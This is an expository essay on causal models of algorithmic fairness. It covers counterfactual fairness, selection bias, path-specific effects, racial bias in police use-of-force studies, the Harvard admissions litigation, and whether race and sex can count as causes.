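Sex at birth is close to random, so Fawkes and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that ignorability holds for sex in a country's whole population. Ignorability can still fail in a dataset if both sex and the measured features affect who is included.

Suppose that half of all men and half of all women would score 160 on the LSAT and the rest would score 150. Sex has no effect on anyone's score, but it affects who applies:

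| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of applying with a score of 160 | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of applying with a score of 150 | 20% | 5% |
| Overall chance of applying | 20% | 12.5% |
| Average score of applicants | 155 | 158 |

Applying is a collider, so sex and score become associated among applicants. Under a model that makes sex a root, the 3-point gap would be an effect of sex. A predictor could be made counterfactually fair under that model by subtracting each group's average, which would leave a man who scored 160 at +5 and a woman who scored 160 at +2. The woman would rank below the man only because low-scoring women had been discouraged from applying, even though each would have scored 160 as a member of the other sex.

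Let S now stand for selection, with S = 1 for people in the dataset. The model needs *ignorability under selection*, which means that X(a) is independent of A among people with S = 1. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model with a root attribute and independent noise can give the correct counterfactuals if and only if this condition holds. They also restate it as a condition on how people enter the data. For every person with attribute a and features x, and for every other value a′,

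P(S(a) = 1 | x, a) / P(S = 1 | a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | x, a) / P(S = 1 | a′).

The left side is the person's chance of entering the data divided by the average chance in their group. The right side is the chance they would have had in the other group, divided by that group's average. For a man with a score of 160 in the example, the left side is 0.2/0.2 = 1 and the right side is 0.2/0.125 = 1.6, so the condition fails. It would hold if being female halved the chance of applying at every score.

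An auditor could defend the condition by showing that the data cover the whole population, as a census does, or are a random sample of it. Otherwise the condition holds only if the influences on selection balance exactly, which would violate faithfulness. Law school applicants are neither the whole population nor a random sample, and Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect an exact balance. Police records are also selected, since they include only people the police stopped or arrested. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) treats selection as a bias of unknown size and calculates how far it could change a fairness measure.

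### A test that can refute the assumption but not confirm it

An auditor can check one consequence of the selection condition. If the condition holds, a woman's chance of being in the data cannot exceed the women's average chance divided by the men's average chance, because no chance can exceed 1. If women with certain characteristics have a higher chance, ignorability under selection is false.

For the Adult census file, Fawkes and colleagues put the limit at 0.475 in their table and 0.477 in their text, a difference that doesn't affect the result. The limit is this low because the file contains only about half as many women as men. Its compilers kept every census respondent who met certain fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who met the rules was therefore certain to be included, so her chance of inclusion was 1, far above the limit.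 For the condition to hold, her chance would have had to be about 2.1 if she had been a man, which is impossible.

If sex is random in the population, no model that makes it a root with independent noise can give the correct counterfactuals for the Adult data. The proof holds whatever the true equations are. Fawkes and colleagues point out that two well-known papers on path-specific fairness used Adult in experiments that rely on these assumptions.

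The limit for the law school data is 0.753, so the data would fail the test only if they included more than three-quarters of the women of some identifiable kind. That is hard to imagine, because so many good students never apply to law school. But passing would not confirm the assumption. In the applicant example above, the limit is 0.125/0.2 = 0.625 and no woman's chance of applying exceeds 0.2, so the data pass easily even though the assumption is false.

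### Other readings of the model's counterfactuals

The model's counterfactuals might still describe something useful, even if they don't describe people born into the other group. The first of two possibilities Fawkes and colleagues consider is that the model might describe people who would have entered the data under either sex, but nobody can tell who these people are. Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients die of unrelated causes during a trial, because they can't identify the patients who would have survived under both treatments.

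Alternatively, the model might describe a change of sex at the moment of application. College grades and test scores would then stay the same because they came earlier, and an auditor would only need to change the sex on the form. The law school model also changes the grades and scores, so it doesn't fit this reading either.

Fawkes and colleagues also describe an applicant with a disability that halves the time available for study. Anyone who reaches law school with such a disability is probably exceptional. But under ignorability, applicants born with the disability would have looked like the other applicants had they been born without it, so the model would treat an exceptional person as an average one.

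Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor would recognise such an applicant. Suppose two applicants both scored 160. The one with the disability would have scored 170 without it, and the other would have scored 150 with it. A predictor that averages each person's two scores gives 165 to the disabled applicant and 155 to the other.

This works if the model includes the fact that the disability lowers scores by 10 points. A model fitted only to applicants may not capture that effect. If only exceptional people with the disability apply, the two groups of applicants could have the same average score. A model that assumes ignorability would then estimate that the disability has no effect, and would give both applicants 160. Silva is therefore right about the definition, but the objection from Fawkes and colleagues holds for the models that researchers usually fit. Silva also agrees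 that selection is a serious problem, and thinks it affects causal modelling in general.

### Race and the regress of parents' race

Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their selection proofs because they don't think ignorability is reasonable for race even in a whole population. In the United States, a child's race at birth is associated with the family's wealth, the parents' schooling and the neighbourhood. If race were assigned by lottery, these would be the same, on average, for every race. They influence most of what an audit later measures, so an auditor whose graph makes race a root and omits them will count their influence as an effect of race. Adding them to the graph doesn't justify keeping race as a root, because their association with race still needs an explanation and a baby's race cannot have caused its parents' schooling.

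Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to share no hidden causes with outcomes. They recognise that a mother's race is a cause of her child's race, and suggest treating it as a protected attribute too. This would account for some of the association between race and outcomes, since the mother's race may have affected her schooling and where she could live. But her race was also associated with her parents' wealth and neighbourhood when she was born. Adding the grandparents' race moves the problem back another generation, with no obvious place to stop.

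Anthis and Veitch (2023) raise a similar difficulty in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, about a Black defendant whom a court has rated as high-risk. If he were White, would his parents be White, or would the change begin with his grandparents? Would he have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood? They leave these questions open and still make the attribute a root in their own model, on the grounds that the other variables in a model typically don't cause it. That is a reasonable defence of one part of the assumption, but race violates the other part, that the attribute shares no cause with other variables, because the parents' race influences both the child's race and the child's neighbourhood.

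Silva denies that counterfactual fairness requires the protected attribute to be a root, meaning a variable with no causes in the causal graph. The definition takes the list of protected attributes as given, and whether to include a mother's race is a value judgement. If the list omits it, the definition allows a predictor to use it. Kusner and colleagues thought that anyone who found this counterintuitive should blame the list, not the definition. If race has causes in the graph, ignorability no longer follows automatically, and the auditor has to model those causes.

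The standard fairness model makes a weaker assumption. It allows race to be associated with measured confounders and requires ignorability only among people with the same values of those confounders. But in the COMPAS audit described earlier, the only measured confounders were age and sex, so family wealth and neighbourhood remained a problem.

### Why these models imply demographic parity

Under a model with a root attribute and independent noise, ignorability also implies that any counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, meaning that its predictions have the same distribution for women and men. If the predictor is counterfactually fair, changing the women's sex would not change the distribution of their predictions. By ignorability, the distribution after the change would be the same as that of the actual men, so the two groups' distributions must already be equal.

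Fawkes and colleagues prove this for the data used to fit the model. They also show that predictors that are fair under the true model are guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity only if ignorability under selection holds. In the applicant example, a predictor that reports the LSAT score is counterfactually fair under the true model, because sex affects nobody's score, but its average prediction is 155 for men and 158 for women. They conclude that when ignorability fails, a predictor built to be fair under one of these models achieves only demographic parity.

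### Whether counterfactual fairness adds anything

Rosenblatt and Witter reach parity in the same way, since their proof requires the hidden variables to be independent of the protected attributes. Silva makes exceptions to this result for predictors that also use variables that came before the attribute, and for versions of counterfactual fairness that exempt some paths.

Silva mainly disputes the converse claim, that a predictor satisfying parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. To do this, Rosenblatt and Witter define the hidden variable as the original predictor's output. Their new predictor returns this variable, so changing the attribute doesn't change the prediction. Silva objects that calling a number a hidden variable doesn't make it a real cause of anything.

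Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they may choose any causal model they like. A company with the same freedom could pass an audit with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Their construction is better evidence that passing an audit under an untested model means little than that the two definitions are the same.

Silva's counterexample generalises the case of the immigrant's income. Suppose each person would have one test score as a member of group 0 and another as a member of group 1. Both scores follow bell curves, and ρ is the correlation between them. A predictor that outputs how many standard deviations a person is above their own group's average satisfies parity. For someone 2 standard deviations above average in their own group, the expected position in the other group is 2ρ standard deviations above average, which is 2 if ρ is 1 but only 1 if ρ is 0.5. The predictor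 is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1, and nobody can measure ρ, even in an experiment.

*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) avoids this uncertainty by assuming that a person's features and attribute determine the noise exactly, so each person has a single counterfactual value under a given model. But the original income model and the version with reversed noise both meet this assumption, and they give different counterfactual values.

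Rosenblatt and Witter also tested the law school models, after dividing the students into four groups by race and sex. If the noise were independent of race and sex, the remainders would have the same distribution in all four groups. The p-value was 0.013 for college grades and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for LSAT scores, so the data refute the remainder model. Subtracting the values predicted from race and sex can leave other differences between the groups' distributions. The knowledge model passed with a p-value of 0.95, but, as with the test on selection, passing doesn't show that its counterfactuals are right. Silva replies that a badly specified model doesn't count against the definition of counterfactual fairness. That is a reasonable reply, but an auditor who skipped this test would have certified the remainder predictor as counterfactually fair.

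Rosenblatt and Witter then compared how different predictors ranked 40 Black men from the data. Two simple methods that adjust each group's scores to achieve parity kept the men in the same order as an unconstrained model. The knowledge model put them in a very different order, and its error was higher (0.936, against 0.919 and 0.921 for the simple methods). Rosenblatt and Witter prefer the simple methods because their rankings are stable and easier to explain. But these results count against their claim of equivalence, since predictors that all satisfied parity could rank the same men very differently.

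*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which came after Silva's reply, still repeats both parts of the claim as established results.

Anthis and Veitch argue that counterfactual fairness can correspond to different group measures, depending on how bias entered the data. Besides demographic parity, they consider *equalized odds*, which requires equal prediction rates among people with the same actual outcome, and *calibration*, which requires equal outcome rates among people with the same prediction. They added an artificial protected attribute to the Adult data, introduced three kinds of bias and measured the gaps left by a counterfactually fair predictor:

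| Source of bias | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in recording the outcome | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection that depends on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection that depends on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

Each kind of bias brings a different gap close to zero. Parity corresponds only to recording errors, such as when police are more likely to record crimes by one group. Fawkes and colleagues likewise found that selection breaks the link to parity. This correspondence between biases and measures requires faithfulness, and the attribute must have no effect on the outcome. The second requirement excludes many of the cases that concern auditors, such as a group whose members default on loans more often because employers discriminate against them.

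Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, give a more exact account of how counterfactual fairness relates to demographic parity when a student's record depends on both hidden ability and the protected attribute. In their model, counterfactual fairness requires demographic parity among students of the same ability. This implies overall parity, because ability is assumed to have the same distribution in every group, but overall parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

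They tested this on Black and White students in the law school data, using the knowledge model to estimate ability. A method that enforced only overall parity left 8.8% of the original predictor's counterfactual unfairness, while their own method left 0.9% with almost the same error. Counterfactual fairness can therefore require more than parity, but the additional requirement depends on having the right measure of ability.

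The same experiment shows how hard that is. When Generali Lince and colleagues instead estimated ability with a neural network, a predictor that used only that estimate still had 69% of the original predictor's violation of overall parity. So the estimate was associated with race, although their graph requires ability to be independent of race. They acknowledge that bias may persist in this situation even after their method aligns the predictions.

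## Deciding which differences between groups to hold constant

Even an auditor who knew the true causal graph would have to decide which differences between groups to hold constant. For example, whether Berkeley's admissions were unfair depends on whether the path from sex through department to admission is *permissible* (not unfair).

Data can't settle which differences between groups to hold constant, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about that choice. For example, two people might agree that teachers steered girls away from engineering and that the engineering department treated all its applicants alike, but disagree about whether the university should make up for what the teachers did.

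### Path-specific fairness

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute on the outcome along disallowed paths. Which paths to disallow depends on the setting. A construction firm may reasonably test applicants' strength even though the test favours men, but an accounting firm has no good reason to. In the construction example, they allow sex to affect hiring through the strength test, but not directly or through an applicant's number of children. Their formula for this example mistakenly measures the allowed path through the strength test, so an auditor who copied it would remove the wrong effect.

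*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applies the idea to individuals. Under its definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every path is unfair (*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, 2022).

Chiappa and Gillam's method corrects each person's record for the unfair influences and leaves the rest alone. Suppose an employer scores applicants by adding their years of experience to their result on a skills test. Being a man adds 2 years of experience, because earlier employers favoured men. Each year of experience adds half a point to the test result, and being a man adds another 3 points for other reasons. A man with 10 years of experience and a test result of 20 has a score of 30. His corrected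 score depends on which influences of sex the auditor accepts:

| Influences of sex that the auditor accepts | Experience | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On experience and on the test | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| On the test only | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Neither | 8 | 16 | 24 |

In the middle row, the man keeps the 3 points that sex added directly to his test result but loses the 1 point that came from his extra experience. All three scores follow from the same records, graph and equations. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), which develops predictors that satisfy such requirements, also leaves the choice of paths to ethical standards and context.

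### Resolving variables

Judging every path separately is laborious. A graph with ten mediators has more than a thousand paths from the attribute to the decision if each mediator influences all the later ones. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) proposes that the auditor judge variables instead. A *resolving variable* is one that the attribute influences in a way the auditor accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a directed path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

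In the Berkeley admissions case, Kilbertus and colleagues treat department choice as a resolving variable, so only the direct arrow from sex to admission would count against the university. With no resolving variables, every directed path from sex to admission counts, which they describe as a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the result is a causal counterpart of equalized odds.

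They call this a skeptical approach because it treats every path as suspect until the auditor clears it. They also describe a benevolent approach, which accepts every path unless it runs through a *proxy*, a variable such as a person's name that stands in for the attribute and should not affect the decision. The two approaches differ on any variable the auditor hasn't classified, such as a postcode, which would count against the decision-maker under the first approach but be acceptable under the second.

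An audit that treats a variable as resolving also accepts the earlier influences that act through it. If department choice is resolving, the audit leaves out the influence of teachers who steered girls away from engineering. An auditor could object to that influence and still accept the influence of the applicants' own interests, but this requires a graph that separates the two, and the Berkeley records contain data on neither. Chiappa and Gillam state that the effect through department choice at Berkeley "is not unfair". They don't discuss why women chose the departments they did, and the reasons could reasonably change a reader's mind about whether the effect is fair.

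### The counterfactual behind a direct effect

Once the auditor has accepted a mediator, the next step is to estimate the effect that doesn't pass through it. An American appeals court in 1996 described the central question in an employment case as whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser translate this into a *nested counterfactual*,

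Y(a, M(a′)).

This is the outcome a person would have if the attribute were a and the mediator M had the value it would have taken if the attribute were a′. For Berkeley, with a as female and a′ as male, it is whether a person would get in as a woman who had applied to the department she would have chosen as a man. The natural direct effect is then

E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′, M(a′))],

where E is the average over all applicants. To calculate it from data, the auditor uses

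Σ over m of (E[Y | a, m] − E[Y | a′, m]) · P(m | a′).

This sum gave the direct effect of 7 points in favour of women at Berkeley. It requires the usual assumptions that the attribute, the mediator and the outcome have no hidden common causes, and one more:

Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′).

One assumption is that how the committee would treat a person as a woman is unrelated to the department that person would have chosen as a man. Statisticians call this a *cross-world assumption* because it relates what would happen to the same person in two incompatible situations.

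If an experimenter could set the sex and department of 100 applicants, the committee might admit half of them under every combination of the two. Suppose that, as men choosing freely, 50 would apply to engineering and 50 to history. The formula then gives a direct effect of zero, which is correct if the applicants' choices as men are unrelated to their chances of admission as women. But the 50 who would choose engineering as men may be the same 50 whom engineering would admit as women, and likewise for history. In that case, all 100 would be admitted as women applying to the departments they would have chosen as men, and the direct effect would be 50 percentage points.

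The experimenter can observe a person's choice of department as a man or the committee's response to that person as a woman, but not both. If the departments people would choose as women are unrelated to everything else, every possible experiment gives the same results whether or not the choice as a man is related to the response as a woman. A perfect match between the two is far-fetched, but a weaker relationship is not. Independent noise implies the cross-world assumption that the two are unrelated, so an auditor who assumes independent noise has also made that assumption, perhaps without noticing.

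One way around the problem is to use the controlled direct effect, which is measured with everyone placed in the same department. It doesn't depend on what anyone would have chosen, but it may differ between departments. Another way is to split the attribute into parts. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of smoking, which exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. A nicotine patch supplies nicotine without smoke, so researchers can study a combination that would otherwise be imaginary. Similarly, an experimenter could let applicants choose a department and then change the sex on the completed form. This would measure the committee's response to the sex on the form, which is narrower than the effect of having grown up as a girl or a boy.

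### Direct effects and the detail of the graph

A direct effect is the part of an effect that doesn't pass through the mediators the auditor has listed, so a longer list can make it smaller. *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020) illustrates this with race and wages. Suppose two researchers agree that employers channel Black and white workers into different parts of the labour market, and that this affects their pay. One draws labour-market position as a mediator, and the other leaves it as part of the arrow from race to wages. They agree about all the causes but report different direct effects, and therefore different amounts of discrimination if they use the direct effect to measure it.

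Nabi and Shpitser's analysis of COMPAS has this problem. Their graph contains race, prior convictions, demographic variables such as age and sex, and the outcome. For illustration, they assume that an effect of race through prior convictions is fair. They estimate that a white defendant's odds of a high-risk classification would have been 2.1 times as high if he had been African-American, and conclude that the tool is severely discriminatory.

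But the tool does not use race as an input, as they acknowledge, so the remaining difference must come from inputs that their graph leaves out. COMPAS also draws on family history and social status. A defender of the tool could add these as mediators and call them permissible, which might shrink the direct effect to zero. A critic could reply that the criminal records of a defendant's relatives are no basis for a prison decision. A better estimate of the direct effect wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what courts may take into account.

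### Force against people the police have already stopped

In policing, the disputed mediator is the stop. Researchers use police records of the people officers stopped to study whether officers then used force more readily against Black people. This holds the decision to stop constant.

The best-known estimates come from *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (Fryer, 2016), which analysed about five million stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013. Officers had to record whether they used force, from putting their hands on someone to striking them with a baton. In the raw data, Black and Hispanic people were more than 50% more likely than white people to experience some force. After Fryer controlled for 125 variables, including the location and the civilian's behaviour, the odds were still 17.8% higher for Black people and 12.2% higher for Hispanic people.

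Shootings seemed to follow a different pattern. In Houston, Fryer compared police shootings with a random sample of arrests for offences such as attacking an officer and resisting or evading arrest. With controls, officers were 27.4% less likely to shoot at Black people than at people who were neither Black nor Hispanic. The estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant, and Fryer reported no racial difference in shootings.

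Fryer stated that his results applied only to people who had already interacted with the police, and tried to gauge whether bias affected who those people were. He found large racial differences in stops if officers are assumed to stop whomever they like, but very little evidence of bias if they are assumed to be trying to prevent violent crime. The second assumption treats differences in violent crime as a legitimate reason for differences in stops, so it already includes a judgement that this causal path is permissible.

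### How biased stops can hide biased force

An example shows why it matters how people come to be included in stop records. Suppose officers see 2,000 white people and 2,000 Black people. In each group, 200 are involved in something serious, such as an assault, and 1,800 in something minor, such as jaywalking. Officers stop everyone in the serious cases. In the minor cases, they stop 10% of white people and 40% of Black people. They use force in half of the serious stops in each group. In the minor stops, they use force against 5% of the white people and 10% of the Black people they stop.

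| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Serious stops | 200 | 200 |
| Minor stops | 180 | 720 |
| Uses of force in serious stops | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| Uses of force in minor stops | 9 (5%) | 72 (10%) |
| Force per stop | 109 of 380 (28.7%) | 172 of 920 (18.7%) |
| Force per person seen | 109 of 2,000 (5.5%) | 172 of 2,000 (8.6%) |

In minor cases, officers stop Black people four times as often as white people and are twice as likely to use force once they have stopped them. Across all stops, however, the share involving force is 10 percentage points lower for Black people, because the extra stops are for minor matters that seldom lead to force. A researcher who had only the totals might conclude that officers are biased against white people.

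Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, raised this objection to Fryer's analysis and to many similar studies. They divide encounters into three groups, according to whether officers would stop a person of any race, only a minority civilian, or nobody. Stops of white people come from the first group, while stops of minority civilians come from the first two, and the records don't show which of the two a given stop belongs to.

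Their correction takes the difference in force per stop and adds the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white, multiplied by the rate of force in white stops. In the example, 540 of the 920 stops of Black people, or 58.7%, happened only because the person was Black. The correction is therefore

−10.0 + 0.587 × 28.7 = 6.8 percentage points.

Out of 920 stops, that makes 63 uses of force that would not have happened to white people, which matches the table (172 − 109 = 63).

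For real stops, nobody knows the share that the correction requires. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that stop records alone are compatible with almost any value. For Black civilians they used 32%, from an earlier analysis that compared New York stops in 1998 and 1999 with previous arrests. A second analysis with a different method implied at least 34%. Using the earlier analysis, Knox and colleagues estimated that 39% of about 780,000 recorded uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have happened if the civilians had been white, compared with about 10% under the conventional method.

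The two figures differ mainly because the correction counts force that follows from a biased stop. The correction assumes that officers report every use of force, and that they never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass. It also assumes that force is at least as likely in encounters that always lead to a stop as in those where the stop depends on race, and that officers encounter minority and white civilians in comparable circumstances, after allowing for the recorded variables. Nobody can test the last assumption without data on people the police did not stop. The correction is therefore strong evidence that the conventional method can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence that the true figure is 39%.

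The researchers have corrected two numerical errors, neither of which affects the argument. Their article said that bias led officers to push at least 26 more Hispanic people against a wall per 1,000 encounters. The *Erratum* (2020) changes this figure to 22, compared with 2.4 under the conventional method. The *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a table of results for Black civilians used 35% instead of 32% as the share of biased stops.

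The direction of the error also depends on the assumptions. Suppose officers stop everyone with a broken tail light and use force in 5% of those stops. They also stop Black people, but not white people, on a vague suspicion that they are armed, and use force in 20% of those stops. If the two kinds of stop are equally common among Black people, officers use force in 12.5% of stops of Black people and 5% of stops of white people, even if they would have used force just as often against white people stopped for the same reasons. The comparison now exaggerates bias in the decision to use force. *Bias both ways*, a commentary on the dispute, argues that selection can lead researchers to overestimate one type of discrimination while underestimating another.

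### When a comparison among stopped people is valid

In the example, a researcher who knew how serious each case was could detect the bias in officers' use of force. Officers use force equally often against both groups in serious stops, but twice as often against Black people as against white people in minor ones. If each group had the same mix of serious and minor cases as all 1,300 stops combined, the rates of force would be 18.8% for white people and 22.3% for Black people. The rate is 3.5 points higher for Black people after this adjustment, whereas the raw comparison showed a higher rate for white people.

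*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general condition for such a comparison, called *subset ignorability*. Among people who reached the second decision and have the same recorded characteristics, race must be unrelated to how the decision-maker would treat them if they were perceived as white or as Black. This resembles ignorability under selection, but it concerns race as perceived at the second decision, so it doesn't require the first decision to be fair.

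In the main example, a police officer arrests someone and writes a report, and a prosecutor reads the file and decides whether to press charges. The officer may have discriminated, but the arrest was over before the prosecutor learned the person's race. If researchers have everything the prosecutor read, they can compare files that differ only in the person's stated race. The comparison fails if the prosecutor also saw witness statements that the researchers lack, and such statements are more common in white people's cases.

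Gaebler and colleagues accept that the officer's report may itself be discriminatory, and that criminal records may reflect long-standing discrimination. This comparison leaves out both kinds of discrimination because they want to measure only what the prosecutor added.

Knox and colleagues responded in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020) that subset ignorability is implausible for police use of force. An officer's suspicion or mood can influence both the decision to stop someone and the decision to use force, and the records don't capture it. Subset ignorability could then hold only if different biases happened to cancel exactly, as in the violations of faithfulness described earlier. Knox and colleagues accept that the condition holds without that coincidence if stops are free of racial bias, or if no unrecorded factor affects both decisions.

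The worked example belongs to the second of these cases, because only race and seriousness affect both stops and force. The prosecutor's decision may come close to that case when researchers have the complete file. A street stop usually won't, because the same officer makes both decisions within minutes. Gaebler and colleagues describe police use of force as a difficult case for their approach. Their reply therefore supports many studies of charging and sentencing, but it does little for the studies of force that Knox and colleagues criticised.

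Controlling for seriousness also requires officers to record it honestly. Suppose they recorded 100 of the 720 minor stops of Black people as serious, and force was no more common in those than in other minor stops. The records would then contain 300 serious stops of Black people, with force used in 110 of them, or 36.7%. The rate in serious stops of white people would still be 50%. Averaged over the recorded mix of cases, the rate of force would be 22.3% for white people and 20.3% for Black people, so the bias would again appear to be against white people. Fryer's Houston comparison may have the same problem. Officers decide when to arrest someone for resisting or evading arrest, and if they arrest Black people more readily, the comparison group will contain more Black people who posed little danger.

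Even with perfect records, the two sides would report different numbers because they hold different things constant. In the example, officers used force in 72 minor stops of Black people and would have done so in 36 at the white rate, so controlling for seriousness gives 36 uses of force due to bias. The correction by Knox and colleagues gives 63, because it adds the 27 uses of force expected, at the white rate of 5%, in the 540 stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Someone deciding whether to retrain officers in the use of force might want the first number, while someone deciding whether to restrict stops would need the second.

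Gaebler and colleagues add that no starting point is neutral. The stop is a mediator if a study begins with the people officers see, but part of the background if it begins with the people they stop. Even the earlier starting point takes as given where the police department sent its patrols, and the department may have chosen those neighbourhoods because of their racial composition. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out such decisions.

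Better data would help with the factual part of the dispute. If researchers knew how many white and minority civilians officers encountered in comparable circumstances, they could calculate the effect of race on force across all encounters without estimating the share of biased stops. Knox and colleagues suggest recording passing cars with highway cameras and linking their licence plates to police records. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) recommends data on people's movements. It also warns that the decision to stop someone may be the largest component of discrimination, so leaving it out could substantively change a study's conclusion.

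### The personal rating at Harvard

Opposing experts in discrimination cases mostly agree on how to do the calculations but disagree about which variables to include, according to the essay in Phenomenal World. In a prominent example, Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard in 2014, accusing it of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Two economists analysed the admissions records, Peter Arcidiacono for the plaintiff and David Card for Harvard.

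Harvard's admissions staff gave each applicant several ratings, including academic, extracurricular and personal ones. The personal rating covered qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership, which staff judged from essays, recommendation letters and interviews. Asian American applicants had higher academic ratings than white applicants on average, but lower personal ratings.

Arcidiacono left the personal rating out of his main model because he thought racial bias had influenced it. Controlling for a biased rating would hide discrimination, as controlling for officers' biased descriptions would in the policing example. Using this model, he estimated that an Asian American man who came from a family that was not disadvantaged and had a 25% chance of admission would have had a chance of about 35% if he had been white.

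Card included the rating because he thought it contained real information about applicants that the other variables missed, and that leaving it out would make Harvard's response to that information look like a response to race. He found no statistically significant penalty overall.

Arcidiacono and Card also analysed different sets of applicants. Arcidiacono excluded recruited athletes, children of alumni and some other applicants with special advantages, while Card kept them in. In a later article, Arcidiacono and two colleagues estimated that Harvard would have admitted 19% more Asian American applicants without the penalty against them. Adding the personal rating to their model removed less than half of the estimated penalty. The choice about the rating therefore mattered a great deal, but it was not the only reason Arcidiacono and Card reached opposite conclusions.

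The trial judge considered models with and without the personal rating. She accepted that Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings than white applicants with similar records, but thought that teachers' and counsellors' recommendations might explain some of the difference. In 2019 she ruled that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian American applicants. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's use of race in admissions, but did not settle the economists' dispute about the rating.

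An experiment could settle part of that dispute. If staff rated the same files with and without information about race, any difference between the two sets of ratings would show bias among the staff. But if teachers had written less warm letters for Asian American students, those students could still receive lower ratings from staff who knew nothing about race. Someone would then have to decide whether Harvard may rely on those letters.

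## What the variable called race or sex stands for

The experiment suggested for Harvard would change what staff knew about an applicant's race and leave the applicant's life as it was. Most causal audits ask the larger question of what would have happened if the person had been of another race. Some statisticians think this question has no answer. Others think it has one but disagree about what would have to change. The officials who compile records also seldom explain how they decided on anyone's race or sex.

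### "No causation without manipulation"

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, accepted as causes only things that could, in principle, be treatments in an experiment, even an unethical or impractical one. Suppose a student does well in an exam. Her teacher's coaching could be a cause, since the teacher could have withheld it. Holland was unsure about her own studying, because an experimenter could prevent her from studying but could not make her study and verify that she had. He classed being a woman as an *attribute*, which can't change unless the student becomes a different student. On his view, saying that she did well because she is a woman means only that women did better in the exam than men.

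Holland's slogan for this view was "no causation without manipulation". If he was right, it is meaningless to say that a prediction is counterfactually fair or that sex has no direct effect on an admissions office's decisions.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, breaks the argument into steps, which in shortened form are as follows:

1. Race is a necessary property of a person, so nobody could have been of another race.
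2. A statement about what would have happened to someone of another race starts from an impossibility, so it can't be true in any informative sense.
3. The effect of race on a person is the difference between their outcomes under two races. One of those outcomes doesn't exist even in principle, so the effect is undefined.
4. Every cause has a defined effect.
5. Race is therefore not a cause.

The same steps apply to sex.

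### Replies to Holland

Marcellesi rejects the premise that every cause has a defined effect, and uses one of Holland's examples against it. Secondary schools admit pupils on their results, yet Holland denied that a pupil's achievement in primary school could cause the choice of a secondary school, since nobody can administer achievement as a treatment. If Holland's framework can't represent this influence, the framework is more likely to be wrong than the causal claim.

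Marcellesi also rejects the premise that nobody could have been a different race. A state of affairs can be possible even if no experiment could bring it about. And he describes an experiment that could change a person's race, if race depends on some mixture of biology and environment. Thirty days after conception, researchers would alter the genes of embryos at random and swap the embryos between mothers. The experiment would be monstrous, and nobody could do it today, but it would not break any law of nature.

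He concedes that it would not work if race is a matter of descent, because no swap can change who a person's biological parents were. This is a large concession because American officials have often defined race by descent. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the census in the late 19th century had categories such as "quadroon" and "octoroon" for fractions of Black ancestry.

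Pearl rejects the link between causes and experiments. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he argues that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, so sex is a cause because hormone levels and height depend on it. He was answering the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, who doubted that obesity has a well-defined effect on lifespan because people can reach the same body mass index through diet or exercise, and may live for different lengths of time as a result. Pearl replies that a driver can likewise change the pressure in a tyre only by changing the amount of gas, its temperature or its volume, but nobody doubts that tyre pressure affects how bumpy the road feels. Clark Glymour, co-inventor of the PC algorithm, and Maria Glymour had already taken Pearl's side in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*.

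The reply works for tyres because a tyre responds to a given pressure in the same way however the air got there. For obesity, Pearl assumes that someone can list the factors that make it up. Auditors have no agreed list for race, and different parts of society respond to different things. A loan officer responds to a face or an accent, while a school district responds to an address.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, suggests that the problem with race is often that there are too many possible interventions, rather than too few. An experimenter might change someone's appearance, how other people in one setting see them, or even the racial disparities in their society, and these changes would have different effects. The embryo experiment is the wrong one for most discrimination cases, because a woman who had lived her whole life as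 a member of another race might never have applied for the job that an employer denied her last week. Weinberger cares about whether her race could vary while her other characteristics stayed the same, which is a form of the assumption called modularity, and doubts that it matters whether she would still be the same person.

Holland's argument therefore does not rule out race and sex as causes, but it does mean that the auditor has to specify the change.

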